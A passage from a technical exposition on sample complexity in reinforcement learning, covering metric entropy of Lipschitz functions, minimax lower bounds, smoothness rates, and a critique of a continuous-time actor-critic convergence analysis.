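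Covering numbers also apply to a set of functions if we measure the distance between two functions by their largest difference at any point. If k is just under L/(2ε), the functions with bumps are more than 2ε apart, so no ball of radius ε contains two of them. The covering number of the class of Lipschitz functions is therefore at least 2^(k^d). Its base-2 logarithm, the metric entropy H(ε), is the number of bits it takes to specify a function in the class to within ε, and it is at least about (L/(2ε))^d.

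The number of functions is not much larger than this. Take k to be L/ε, rounded up, and round the value at each cell's centre to the nearest multiple of ε. The rounding error is at most ε/2, and V changes by at most another ε/2 between the centre and the rest of the cell. The rounded values therefore describe V to within ε. Now list the cells in an order in which each is next to the one before it. Neighbouring centres differ in value by at most ε, so each rounded value is either the same as the previous one or one step higher or lower. If V lies between 0 and V_max, the first cell has at most V_max/ε + 2 possible values and each later cell has three. This gives

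H(ε) ≤ log₂(V_max/ε + 2) + 1.6 k^d.

For small ε the first term is negligible, so metric entropy grows as (L/ε)^d, up to constants that depend on d. This is the Lipschitz case of a theorem in Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (1959), where "capacity" means the logarithm of the packing number.

Lanthaler proves a lower bound of the same kind for any metric space K. He takes points of K that are 6ε apart and, at each point, chooses whether to place a hat of height 3ε. For L = 1 and ε up to 1/3, this shows that H(ε), the logarithm of the covering number of the functions, is at least N(K, 6ε), the covering number of the domain itself.

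All these counts depend on measuring distance by the largest difference. Two functions that differ in only one of 10^14 cells are far apart by this measure, but their average difference is tiny. For average distance, Lanthaler selects at least exp(k^d/8) patterns of bumps, any two of which differ in at least a quarter of the cells. The entropy therefore still grows as (1/ε)^d, but his bound applies only when ε is below about 0.046/d, or 0.0023 in twenty dimensions. At coarser accuracies the entropy can be far smaller. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (Bizeul and Klartag, 2025) gives an estimate for Gaussian inputs with L = 1 and ε above d^(−1/4). The entropy in root-mean-square distance is then roughly the number of ways to choose c/ε² of the d coordinates, for some constant c. For a fixed ε, this grows as a power of d, not exponentially.

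### Families with a fixed number of parameters

A family of functions with p adjustable parameters is much smaller. Suppose each parameter lies between 0 and 1, and changing the parameters by a distance t changes the function by at most Bt everywhere. Covering the parameter cube with balls of radius ε/B then covers the family to within ε. This takes about (B/2ε)^p balls, so the metric entropy is at most about p log₂(B/2ε). Halving ε adds only one bit per parameter to this bound.

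Bellman and Dreyfus's polynomial of degree 10 in five variables has 3,003 coefficients, so halving ε adds 3,003 bits. Halving ε for the class of all Lipschitz functions of five variables multiplies the number of bits by 32.

A neural network critic also has a fixed number of parameters, each stored with limited precision. With p parameters of b bits each, it can represent at most 2^(pb) functions. An estimate with an error below ε can match only one pattern of bumps on a grid with k = L/(2ε), so a critic needs pb ≥ (L/2ε)^d to approximate every Lipschitz function that well. With L = 1, an error below 0.1 and 32-bit parameters, this means about 305,000 parameters in ten dimensions and three trillion in twenty. Nearly all patterns need almost this many bits, since a critic with a hundred bits fewer than there are cells can match at most one pattern in 2^100.

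Counting only the parameters, and not the bits needed to store each one, would give no such limit. Lanthaler cites a result that a network of fixed size can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy if it uses a specially built activation function (the nonlinear function applied at each unit). The digits of its few weights must then hold the information that a larger network would spread over many weights.

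Metric entropy also appears in guarantees for learning. Belomestny and colleagues describe fitted value iteration. Each round uses a simulator to estimate updated values at randomly drawn states, then fits a function from a chosen family to those estimates. The number of states and simulator calls in the guarantee is polynomial in the logarithm of the family's covering number. For a family with p parameters, this is a manageable power of p, up to logarithms, but for the class of all Lipschitz functions it is a power of (L/ε)^d. Choosing a small family can add error that more data does not reduce, because the guarantee includes a term for how far one Bellman update can take a function outside the family.

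### Why compactness does not help

The domain of the value function is compact, so its covering number is finite for every positive radius, and a finite number of samples is always enough to guarantee a small error. On an unbounded line, no finite number is enough, because there is room for infinitely many separate bumps. When the domain is compact, the set of Lipschitz functions with constant L and values in a fixed range is also compact, so its metric entropy is finite.

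But compactness doesn't limit how large these finite numbers are. If distance is the largest coordinate difference, points in the unit cube are at most 1 apart in any dimension, yet covering the cube with balls of radius 0.1 takes 25 balls in two dimensions and about 10^14 in twenty. As the radius shrinks, the covering number grows at a rate that depends on the dimension of the set, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates. *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) uses this possibility in bounds for learning from recorded data.

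For some compact sets, the covering number grows faster than any power of 1/ε. One example comes from controlling the heating of a metal rod, where the state is the temperature at every point along the rod. The temperature profiles whose size and slope, each averaged along the rod, stay below fixed limits form a compact set under root-mean-square distance. Lanthaler cites entropy bounds for such sets which imply that the covering number is at least of order exp(c/ε) for some constant c. If the value function is known only to be Lipschitz on this set, a method therefore needs at least order exp(c′/ε) exact samples, where the constant c′ depends on L. Halving ε roughly squares this bound.

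## How many noisy samples a Lipschitz function needs

When the air pushes a pendulum at random, a single run doesn't give the exact value of a state, so a learner has to average out errors as well as cover the domain. In the simplest version of this problem, regression, each sample has independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², and the learner knows only that V is Lipschitz with constant L in coordinate-wise distance. The learner needed (L/2ε)^d samples when they were exact. With noise, the number grows as σ²L^d ε^(−(d+2)), and no method can lower the exponent d + 2.

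### Averaging within cells

One simple method cuts the unit cube into cells of side h and estimates V throughout each cell by the average of the samples that fall there. The estimate has two sources of error. The average mixes values of V from different parts of the cell, which differ from V(x) by at most Lh. This part is the bias. The noise also leaves an error, because the average of N independent errors has variance σ²/N. The expected squared error at any state is therefore at most

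L²h² + σ²/N.

Cells of side h = ε/L keep the first term at ε², and N = σ²/ε² samples per cell do the same for the second. There are (L/ε)^d cells, so the total is

n = (L/ε)^d × σ²/ε² = σ² L^d ε^(−(d+2)).

The squared error is then at most 2ε², so its root is about 1.4ε.

The d in the exponent comes from the number of cells and the 2 from the repeated samples in each. If σ is smaller than ε, one sample per cell is enough and the 2 disappears. Halving ε doubles the number of cells along every axis and quadruples the samples each cell needs, which multiplies the data by 2^(d+2). At d = 10 this factor is 4,096. Solving the formula for ε gives the error that n samples achieve,

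ε = (σ² L^d / n)^(1/(d+2)),

so the error shrinks as n^(−1/(d+2)). With d = 1, a thousand times as much data cuts the error by a factor of ten. With d = 10, it cuts the error by a factor of 1.8.

If the sample points are random, some cells receive few samples and some receive none. Györfi (2018) proves a bound for this case in *Nonparametric Estimations and Predictions*, using Euclidean distance. The diagonal of a cell has length h√d, so the squared bias becomes dL²h². The method returns zero in an empty cell, which adds a term proportional to the largest value of V². With the best choice of h, the squared error is still at most a constant times n^(−2/(d+2)).

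When a learner has too little data, most cells contain no samples. With 23 coordinates, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, there are 10^23 cells. Ten million samples reach at most one cell in 10^16, and the estimate is zero in all the others.

Averaging over a wider region reduces noise but increases bias. Györfi gives an example with 200 simulated points on a line and a nearest-neighbour estimate, which averages the k samples closest to x. The mean-square error is 0.012 for k = 3, 0.004 for k = 12 and 0.010 for k = 50. The best k or h depends on L and σ, which a learner seldom knows. If the samples are bounded, the learner can fit estimates with many values of h to half of the data and use the other half to pick the best one. Györfi proves that this increases the error by at most a constant factor. *On the pointwise and sup-norm errors for local regression estimators* (2025) lists cell averages, nearest-neighbour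 estimates and kernel estimates (which average all samples within a set distance) as optimal for Lipschitz functions.

These bounds concern average error. Keeping the error small at every state takes somewhat more data, because with many cells, the noise will average out unusually badly in some of them. Among a million cells, the worst average is typically about five standard deviations off, so each cell needs roughly 25 times as many samples to bring the worst one within ε. In general, the extra factor is about twice the logarithm of the number of cells, or 2d ln(L/ε). For 23 coordinates and ε = 0.1, it is 106, which is small compared with 10^25.

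### Why no method has a smaller exponent

A rough calculation gives a lower bound that matches the number of samples cell averaging needs. The metric entropy of the Lipschitz class is about (L/ε)^d, so it takes about that many bits to specify V to within ε. A sample with noise σ provides on the order of ε²/σ² bits about a difference of size ε. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives σ²L^d ε^(−(d+2)) samples.

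Kandasamy, in *Nonparametric Methods*, turns this idea into a step-by-step proof for functions of one variable. The proof also works for d variables if cubes replace intervals. The running example has d = 6, L = σ = 1 and cells of side h = 0.1.

The proof reuses the hats from the count of Lipschitz functions, but now each of the m = h^(−d) cells either contains a hat of height Lh/2 or is flat. In the example, the hats are 0.05 high and there are a million cells, so there are 2^1,000,000 functions.

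**A well-separated subset.** Two functions that differ in only one cell are almost equal on average, so a learner that confuses them has little error. Kandasamy, Pickens and Shimizu (2023) explain in *Varshamov-Gilbert lemma, Nonparametric regression* why this undermines a direct argument. The closest pairs differ in one cell and the farthest in all m, so the functions are easy to tell apart relative to how little the closest ones differ. The Varshamov–Gilbert lemma removes the close pairs by guaranteeing, for m ≥ 8, at least 2^(m/8) patterns, any two of which differ in at least m/8 cells.

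Choosing patterns greedily proves the lemma for large m. Each step picks any remaining pattern and discards all those that differ from it in fewer than m/8 cells. A step discards at most about 2^(0.544m) of the 2^m patterns, so there are at least 2^(0.456m) steps, which is more than enough for the lemma.

The average of a squared hat over its cell is 2/((d+1)(d+2)) times its squared height. Any two functions in the subset are therefore at least

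Lh / (4√((d+1)(d+2)))

apart in root-mean-square distance. In the example this is 0.0033.

**Information per sample.** The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions measures how strongly, on average, one sample from the first favours it over the second. For two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means t apart, it equals t²/(2σ²). If the noise is normal and x is uniformly random, the divergence between any two of the bump functions is at most

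L²h² / (4σ²(d+1)(d+2))

per sample, or 0.000045 in the example. Independent samples add up, so n samples supply at most n times as much. The height of the hats enters this formula squared, and this is where the 2 in the exponent comes from. Hats half as high provide a quarter of the evidence per sample.

**Fano's inequality.** Draw one of the M functions in the subset at random and let any rule guess which one it was from the data. Chen and Xi (2020), in *Minimax Lower Bounds*, state Fano's inequality as

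probability of a wrong guess ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2)/ln M,

where I is the information that the data carry about the choice. It is at most the largest divergence between two of the functions. Since M is at least 2^(m/8), ln M is at least 0.087m. In the example this is about 86,600, and a rule needs about 970 million samples before I can reach half of it. With fewer, the rule guesses wrong at least about half the time.

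If an estimate of V is closer to the true function than half the separation, we can guess the true function correctly by picking the function in the subset nearest to the estimate. So any method with fewer than 970 million samples must have an error of at least 0.0017 about half the time.

For general h, the data identify the function only if nL²h²/σ² is at least of order h^(−d), the number of cells. With fewer samples, the error is of order Lh. With ε = Lh, n must therefore be at least of order σ²L^d ε^(−(d+2)), the same order as for cell averaging. The d comes from the number of hats to identify, just as it came from the number of averages in cell averaging.

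The two bounds have the same exponent but very different constants. With a billion samples in six dimensions, cell averaging guarantees an error of about 0.1, while the lower bound rules out only errors below 0.0017.

Letting the learner choose its sample points hardly changes this argument and leaves the exponent the same. Sampling only at the peaks of the hats gives at most (d+1)(d+2)/2 times as much information per sample as sampling at random, a factor of 28 in six dimensions. The same limit applies if the learner uses earlier results to decide where to sample next.

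Chen and Xi derive the result for one variable by inserting the covering number of the Lipschitz class directly into a refined version of Fano's inequality, so they don't need to construct any bumps. They find that the worst-case error is at least of order (σ²/n)^(1/3).

### What the formula gives in numbers

The table sets L = σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, so cell averaging takes 10^(d+2) samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a Q-function, d includes the action coordinates. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (Shah, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives the exponent as the state dimension plus the action dimension plus 2.

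| d | Example | Cell averaging, 10^(d+2) | Too few for an error below 0.1 everywhere, 100 × 5^d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mileage of one bus engine | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2 | One pendulum | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 6 | Three linked pendulums | 100 million | 1.6 million |
| 12 | Drone with 12 state variables | 10^14 | 24 billion |
| 23 | Q-function with 17 state variables and 6 motors | 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^18 |

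The last column comes from a simpler argument for worst-case error. The function has a hat of height 0.1, pointing either up or down, in each of 5^d cells of side 0.2. To keep its error below 0.1 everywhere, the learner must get every direction right. The average of 100 samples at a cell's centre has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the learner gets that cell wrong 16% of the time. If it fixes its sample points in advance, it gets at least one cell wrong 58% of the time with five cells and 99% of the time with 25.

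If each sample is a one-minute run on a real machine, 10,000 samples take a week and 100 million take 190 years. A simulator a million times faster than real time would produce the 100 million in 100 minutes, but the 10^14 samples needed at d = 12 would still take 190 years.

A noise level of σ = 1 is rather high here, since V varies by at most 1 over the cube. On the pendulum's scale, where V runs from 0 to 100, σ = 1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 100. A total reward that always lies between 0 and 100 can have a standard deviation of at most 50. Using 50 instead of 100 divides the counts in the table by four, which matters little for the later rows.

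For average error, the larger counts are too pessimistic at this accuracy. The Fano argument gives no bound at d = 23 until ε falls below about 0.005, because larger errors would require hats wider than the cube. Other methods do far better than cells in this range. For example, a learner can write V as a sum of products of cosine waves. A Lipschitz function has little weight on the high-frequency waves, so with L = 1 and d = 23, about 5.4 million low-frequency ones approximate V to within 0.1 on average. Estimating their coefficients from a billion uniformly random samples gives a root-mean-square error below 0.13. But as ε becomes small, the number of waves grows as ε^(−d), and the number of samples needed again grows as ε^(−(d + 2)).

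### Smoother functions

A smoother function leaves less room for narrow bumps. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) gives the usual definition of smoothness s = q + r, where q is a whole number and 0 < r ≤ 1. A function has smoothness s if its partial derivatives of order q are Hölder continuous with exponent r and a fixed constant. The Lipschitz case is q = 0 and r = 1.

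Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that the best possible average error for such functions is of order

n^(−s/(2s+d)),

and that for worst-case error n/ln n replaces n. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of ε^(−(2+d/s)) samples. Stone, in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, had earlier derived the exponent for normal noise and sample points whose density is bounded away from zero and infinity.

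The bump argument explains the formula. If derivatives up to order s are bounded, a bump of width h can rise only to a height of order h^s. A bump of height ε must then have a width of at least order ε^(1/s), so only about ε^(−d/s) of them fit into the cube. Determining whether each bump is present still takes on the order of σ²/ε² samples. Smoothness therefore reduces the d in the exponent to d/s but does not change the 2. A learner can reach this rate by fitting a polynomial in each cell instead of an average.

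The exponent is 2 + d/s, so in 23 dimensions it is 25 for a Lipschitz function (s = 1), 13.5 for s = 2 and 3 for s = 23. To keep the exponent fixed as coordinates are added, s must grow in proportion to d. A function of 23 variables needs 23 orders of smoothness to have the same exponent as a Lipschitz function of one variable.

Even that much smoothness would help only when the target error is extremely small. A polynomial of degree 22 in 23 variables has about four trillion coefficients, and a learner that fits such a polynomial in each cell needs at least that many samples per cell. Value functions are often not that smooth. A crease, such as the one in the pendulum's value function where two manoeuvres are equally good, limits s to 1. Where V⋆ has infinite slope, s is the Hölder exponent and lies below 1. With the doubling map's exponent of 0.15, learning would take about ε^(−15) samples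 even with only two state variables.

Stone also covers estimating derivatives, which matters for controllers that adjust an action by following the critic's slope. For a derivative of order m, the error shrinks as n^(−(s−m)/(2s+d)). With s = 2 and six coordinates, estimating values to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−5) samples, and estimating slopes takes on the order of ε^(−10). If V is only Lipschitz, the exponent for slopes is zero, so more data need not make the critic's slopes more accurate.

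### Neural networks

The Fano argument, like the argument for exact samples, applies to every method, including deep networks no matter how long they are trained, provided the Lipschitz condition is the only restriction on V.

According to *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026), results by Schmidt-Hieber show that deep networks reach Stone's rate for general smooth functions up to logarithmic factors, so they match the best classical methods without beating them. Networks can beat this rate when the problem has extra structure. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) describes two such cases, one where the function is composed of simpler smooth functions and one where the data lie on a low-dimensional surface.

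A neural network's worst-case error can shrink more slowly than Stone's rate. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. When least squares sets their weights, the worst-case error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/(d+1)), however smooth the target is. At d = 23 that is n^(−1/24), while Stone's worst-case rate for a target with smoothness s = 23 is n^(−1/3) up to logarithms.

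Training time is a separate obstacle. *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* (2025) cites a result on shallow networks of any width trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For some Lipschitz targets, bringing the expected loss below ε takes time at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−2)/4).

### Are the hard functions artificial?

Engineers don't expect a machine's value function to look like a million small hats, and if value functions in practice never resemble the hard ones, it is fair to ask why the bound matters. *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* grants part of this objection, remarking that the class of Lipschitz functions is so large that a very hard target in it is no surprise.

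The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve with n samples, where a method's worst-case error is its error on the function in the class where it does worst. The notes *minimax bounds* defend this criterion as a kind of risk management, since it selects the method with the best guarantee that holds whatever the true function is. A minimax lower bound limits such guarantees by showing that, for every method and every n, some function in the class leads to a large error.

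The theorem's lower bound is for the hardest Lipschitz functions, and a given robot's value function may not be one of them. A program that always outputs the pendulum's true V needs no samples on that pendulum, and the theorem still holds because the program fails on other systems. With fewer than the billions of samples the table lists for the drone, a learner that knows only the Lipschitz constant cannot guarantee the stated worst-case accuracy, but it may still learn the drone's own value function. The hardest functions also change with the number of samples, with narrower bumps for a billion samples than for a million.

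A method can't get around the hard functions by treating a few of them as special cases, because Fano's inequality bounds the average probability of a wrong guess over the whole subset. A method that does well on some patterns must therefore do badly on many others. The Bellman equation doesn't exclude the hard functions either, because every bounded Lipschitz function is the value function of some system. Maran and colleagues showed that dynamics that look gentle at every step can still produce a steep value function.

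Similar functions also appear in trained networks. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) studies the solutions at which gradient descent with a given step size can settle. Its function class differs from the Lipschitz one, and the hard functions are bumps that move and change width without becoming lower. In experiments, training tended to produce functions of this kind. This is evidence about what networks learn, not about the true value functions of machines, but it makes the hard cases harder to dismiss as artificial. In six dimensions, halving the guaranteed squared error for these solutions takes about 5,000 times as much data.

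Some restriction on V is unavoidable, because without one any method can converge arbitrarily slowly, as Györfi points out. An engineer who is sure that her machine's value function has no hidden bumps knows more than a Lipschitz constant, and the number of samples she needs depends on exactly what she knows. If she knew that V depends on only three of its 23 coordinates, and which three, the number of samples needed for cell averaging would fall from 10^25 to 100,000.

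## Small average error and small error everywhere

Critics are usually trained by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error over the sampled states. But Singh and Yee's bound on how much value a greedy policy loses requires a small error at every state, so a proof about a learned controller often has to turn a bound on average error into a bound on worst-case error. The Lipschitz condition makes this possible, but in high dimensions the error can still be large at some states even when the average is tiny.

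### Why training and guarantees use different errors

Average error suits training because a learner can estimate it from a batch of fresh samples. The largest error in the domain is harder to estimate because it may be far above the largest error in the batch.

Guarantees use worst-case error because value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, multiplies that error by at most γ each round, while it can increase the average error. The critic in the earlier example is off by 10 on 1% of the distribution and exact elsewhere, so its root-mean-square error is 1. If every state leads into that 1%, one round with γ = 0.99 raises the root-mean-square error to 9.9. Choosing actions greedily adds to the problem because it favours actions whose value the critic overestimates.

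The same mismatch arises in continuous time, where the Bellman equation becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. The residual is the amount by which a candidate function fails to satisfy this equation. Neural-network solvers minimize the average squared residual, but Nakano's bound on the error in V (*Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations...*, 2026) requires the residual to be small at every point.

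### The transfer lemma

Let g = V̂ − V be the critic's error. If V̂ and V are Lipschitz, so is g, with a constant L no larger than the sum of their constants. Let M be the largest value of |g| and η its root-mean-square value, and suppose the samples are uniform on the unit cube.

Let z be a state where |g| equals M. Since g changes by at most L times the distance moved, |g| is at least M/2 at every state within M/(2L) of z. In coordinate-wise distance, these states fill a cube with sides of M/L. If z is a corner of the domain, only a smaller cube with sides of M/(2L) lies inside. The squared error is therefore at least (M/2)² on a set of volume at least (M/(2L))^d, which gives

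η² ≥ (M/2)² (M/(2L))^d.

Solving for M,

M ≤ 2 L^(d/(d+2)) η^(2/(d+2)).

This assumes that M is at most 2L. If M is larger, |g| is at least M/2 throughout the cube, so M is at most 2η.

The exponent of η is 1/2 for two coordinates and 2/25 for 23. To halve the bound on the worst-case error, a learner must divide the average error by 4 with two coordinates and by about 5,800 with 23. If g is only Hölder with exponent α, Nakano's version of the lemma gives the exponent 2α/(2α+d). If α is 0.15, as it is for the doubling map, a learner with two coordinates must divide the average error by about 200 to halve the bound.

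### A single narrow spike

No proof can improve the exponent, because a single spike attains it. Suppose that the critic is exact except near one corner z of the cube, where its error is

g(x) = max(M − L‖x − z‖, 0).

The spike covers a volume of (M/L)^d, and its mean square over that volume is 2M²/((d+1)(d+2)). Hence

M = ((d+1)(d+2)/2)^(1/(d+2)) L^(d/(d+2)) η^(2/(d+2)),

which differs from the lemma's bound only in the constant. At d = 23 the constant is 1.26 instead of 2.

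The spike is the worst case because any error that reaches M at z and has slope at most L is at least as large as the spike in absolute value at every point, so its average is at least as large too. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) uses the whole spike, including for functions on curved surfaces, and gets a better constant than an argument that stops at half height.

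The table uses the exact formula with L = 1 and uniform samples.

| d | Largest possible error if the average error is 0.01 | Average error that rules out any error above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.00002 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 10^(−8) |
| 23 | 0.87 | 2 × 10^(−14) |

Neural networks commonly compute in single precision, which carries about seven significant digits. An average error of 10^(−8) on values near 1 is too small for that format to resolve.

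The lemma describes what a small average error implies by itself, and a particular method may do much better. A direct proof shows that cell averaging has a worst-case error of order n^(−1/(d+2)), up to logarithms. Its average error is of the same order, and applying the lemma to that would give only n^(−2/(d+2)²), which is about n^(−1/312) in 23 dimensions.

### An actor-critic analysis in continuous time

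Nguyen (2026), in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, uses the transfer lemma to analyse a critic for controllers that act at irregular times. As the time between decisions shrinks, a single action affects the total reward less and less. Q(x,a) then approaches V(x) and no longer ranks the actions. Nguyen therefore learns a rate,

q(x,a) = limit of (Q_u(x,a) − V(x))/u as u goes to 0,

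where Q_u is the value of holding action a for a time u and following the policy afterwards. Each update moves V a small step τ in the direction of a smoothed maximum of q over the actions. A single network represents V + q, and each round fits it by regression to samples of the updated values.

The analysis assumes that the states and actions fill a compact domain and that rewards are bounded. It also assumes that each round draws independent samples whose density is at least some ν_min > 0 everywhere in the domain. Finally, all the critics and their regression targets must obey fixed bounds on their size and Lipschitz constants. With m for the number of state and action coordinates together, the argument runs as follows:

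1. A regression on n samples has a root-mean-square error of order n^(−1/2).
2. By the transfer lemma, its worst-case error is of order n^(−1/(m+2)).
3. Round k uses (k+1)^(m+2) samples, which brings its worst-case error down to about 1/(k+1). Over T rounds these errors add up to about ln T.
4. With τ = T^(−1/2) and u = T^(−1/4), carrying errors from round to round multiplies this sum by about T^(1/4). The finite time steps and the initial error contribute T^(3/4), which is larger.

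The critic's worst-case errors over all T rounds therefore add up to order T^(3/4), and the rounds use order T^(m+3) samples in total. (Nguyen writes L for the number of rounds.) Regret here is the critic's error summed over all the samples. Nguyen bounds it by the size of the largest batch times the sum of the errors, or T^(m+2) × T^(3/4). In terms of the total number of samples K, this is

K^((4m+11)/(4m+12)).

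An exponent below 1 means that the regret per sample eventually goes to zero. At m = 23 the exponent is 103/104, so the bound on regret per sample falls as K^(−1/104), and halving it takes 2^104, or about 2 × 10^31, times as many samples. The 104 is the product of 26, which comes from the growing batches, and 4, which comes from the time steps. Even without any error from the time steps or from carrying errors forward, halving the bound would take 2^26, or about 67 million, times as many samples.

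One of Nguyen's test systems, a simulated running cheetah with 17 state variables and 6 motors, has m = 23. The schedule assigns one sample to the first round, 34 million to the second and 850 billion to the third. Nguyen trained the method on a million simulator steps, and it scored 935, compared with 702 for soft actor-critic, a standard discrete-time method. The theorem cannot explain that score, because a million steps are too few to finish the second round.

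The proof also has a gap. It assumes that each update shrinks the difference between any two critics, but Nguyen justifies this only for u ≥ 1 and then sets u = T^(−1/4), which is below 1. For small u, the same calculation allows an update to enlarge the difference by a factor of about 1 + 2τ/u. A repair may be possible, because the critic's average over the policy's actions still contracts when the policy is held fixed. A smaller oversight is that Nguyen proves the transfer lemma only for balls inside the domain, although the largest error may be on the boundary. Nakano's proof shows that, for a box, including the boundary changes only the constant.

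### Where the fast average rate comes from

The average error in the first step is n^(−1/2), and its exponent does not depend on the dimension. Nguyen gets this rate from three standard lemmas about Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a class can match random signs attached to the samples. The lemmas assume independent samples, a bounded loss that is Lipschitz in the prediction, and networks with bounded weights. For such networks the complexity is at most of order n^(−1/2).

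These bounds assume nothing about the target. They limit the difference between expected loss and loss on the training data (Rebeschini, 2022, *Rademacher Complexity. Examples*). If no network in the class comes close to the target, both losses stay large, but the difference can still be small. To conclude that the critic is accurate, one must also assume that the class contains a good approximation to the target.

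The argument also omits a square root. With squared loss, the expected loss is η², not η, so a bound of n^(−1/2) on the loss gives a root-mean-square error of n^(−1/4). Nakano's analysis does bound the squared loss by n^(−1/2). With this correction, the worst-case error in Nguyen's second step becomes n^(−1/(2m+4)), and round k needs (k+1)^(2m+4) samples to reach the same accuracy. The regret exponent at m = 23 rises from 103/104 to 203/204. A finer analysis of least squares can restore a root-mean-square error of n^(−1/2), multiplied by about the square root of the number of parameters, but only if the class contains the target or something very close to it.

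A network class that can fit every Lipschitz target needs very large weights. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, measure the size of a network's weights by B, the product of its layers' norms, with norms below 1 counted as 1. Their bound on Rademacher complexity on n samples is proportional to B/√n. They also prove that fixed-depth networks need B to be at least of order ε^(−(d−2)/2) to approximate every Lipschitz function of d variables to within ε.

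Two results on networks with a single hidden layer give similar exponents. *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Wojtowytsch and E, 2020) cites a theorem that some Lipschitz functions need weights of about this size even for a small average error. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014) shows that a norm of order ε^(−(d+1)/2) is enough, up to logarithms. For d = 23 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the first result gives 3 × 10^10 and the second gives 10^12.

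These weights bring the dimension back into the number of samples. To guarantee an expected squared error of ε², the bound B/√n must be at most about ε². With B of order ε^(−(d−2)/2), this requires

n ≥ B²/ε⁴ = ε^(−(d+2)),

which is the minimax count for Lipschitz functions. The rate n^(−1/2) looked independent of dimension only because the dimension was hidden in a constant.

Some targets need only modest weights. Wojtowytsch and E trained networks with 1,500 hidden units on 20,000 samples, using inputs of several different dimensions. One target was a difference of two Euclidean distances, which infinitely wide networks of moderate norm can represent exactly. The error on this target fell at nearly the same speed in every dimension. The error on a second target, built from the largest coordinate of the input, fell more slowly in higher dimensions. Both targets were Lipschitz, so the difference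 came from a property that the Lipschitz constant does not measure.

Even if Nguyen's targets are all of the easy kind and the average error is n^(−1/2), the transfer lemma bounds the worst-case error only by n^(−1/(m+2)). Cell averaging achieves that rate, up to logarithms, for every Lipschitz function, so the fast average rate doesn't improve the worst-case bound obtained from the lemma. Bounded weights don't rule out narrow spikes either. If a ReLU network can form a spike, doubling the weights in its first layer, halving those in its last and adjusting the offsets makes the spike half as wide and half as high, while the product of the norms stays about the same.

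### What the density floor requires

If the sampling density on the unit cube is at least ν_min everywhere, a fraction ν_min of the samples are in effect uniform, however the rest are distributed. This lower bound can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only for the uniform distribution. For any other distribution, the lemma holds with η²/ν_min in place of η². If η falls as n^(−1/2), the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to ν_min.

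The floor can become extremely small in high dimensions. Suppose that 23 coordinates vary independently, each with a bell-shaped distribution centred at ½ and the ends of its range three standard deviations away. The density of each coordinate is about 0.027 at either end, so the joint density at a corner of the cube is 0.027^23, or about 10^(−36). This makes the bound on the worst-case error 28 times larger, and bringing it back down takes 10^36 times as many samples.

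Data from a policy are usually further from uniform than this, because the coordinates do not vary independently. A walking robot's joints move together, so its states stay close to a loop that it traces with every stride. Also, if the policy always picks the same action in a given state, the state-action pairs lie on a surface with no volume, so the floor is exactly zero.

Nguyen's main algorithm avoids this by picking actions at random, with probability density proportional to exp(Q/α), where the temperature α sets how random the choice is. If the critic's values for different actions in a state differ by at most 10α, every action has at least 1/22,000 of the density it would have under uniform choice. This lower bound shrinks towards zero as α does, and it gives no guarantee about which states the controller visits.

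Random disturbances can spread out the states. If noise acts on every coordinate, every state has some chance of occurring, and the density has a positive floor on a compact domain. But a state reached only through a disturbance of ten standard deviations has a density about 10^(−22) times that of a typical state. If noise acts on only some coordinates, the floor may be zero. Some states in the box are physically impossible, such as those with a foot below the ground. An engineer can exclude them, but the transfer lemma then requires that the remaining domain have no thin spikes or sheets, because a small ball centered in one would contain too little of the domain.

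Training tends to lower the floor ν_min, but Nguyen's theorem requires the same ν_min in every round. For example, as a robot learns to walk, it falls less often and collects less data about falling. A replay buffer, which stores past transitions for reuse, keeps old falls in the data for a while. Nguyen treats samples from the buffer as independent draws from one fixed distribution, but notes that the distribution changes during training.

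Average error does not limit the critic's error at states where the density is zero. The Lipschitz condition still limits it, because the error at an unvisited state is at most the error at the nearest visited state plus L times the distance between them. In 23 dimensions, that distance is large even with ideal data. If a million samples are drawn uniformly from a cube with sides of length 1, a typical state differs from its nearest sample by at least about 0.27 in some coordinate.

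A learner that can start a simulator in any state can meet the density condition by drawing states and actions uniformly. Nakano's solver draws its points uniformly from a box, which it can do because its equation is known and can be evaluated anywhere.

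## Learning Q-functions from observed transitions

A robot at work does not observe noisy values of its value function, only transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Q-learning therefore builds its targets from its own current estimate, as the critic in an actor-critic method does. After a transition from x to x′ under action a, it moves Q(x,a) towards the target

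r + γ max over b of Q(x′,b).

If the Q in this target were already Q⋆, the Bellman equation would make the target an unbiased noisy sample of Q⋆(x,a), and learning from transitions would be regression. In practice, Q starts out wrong and the robot cannot choose x freely. These differences multiply the number of samples needed by large factors, which depend on the discount factor and on how easily the robot can move around its state space, but under favourable conditions they leave regression's exponent of d + 2 unchanged.

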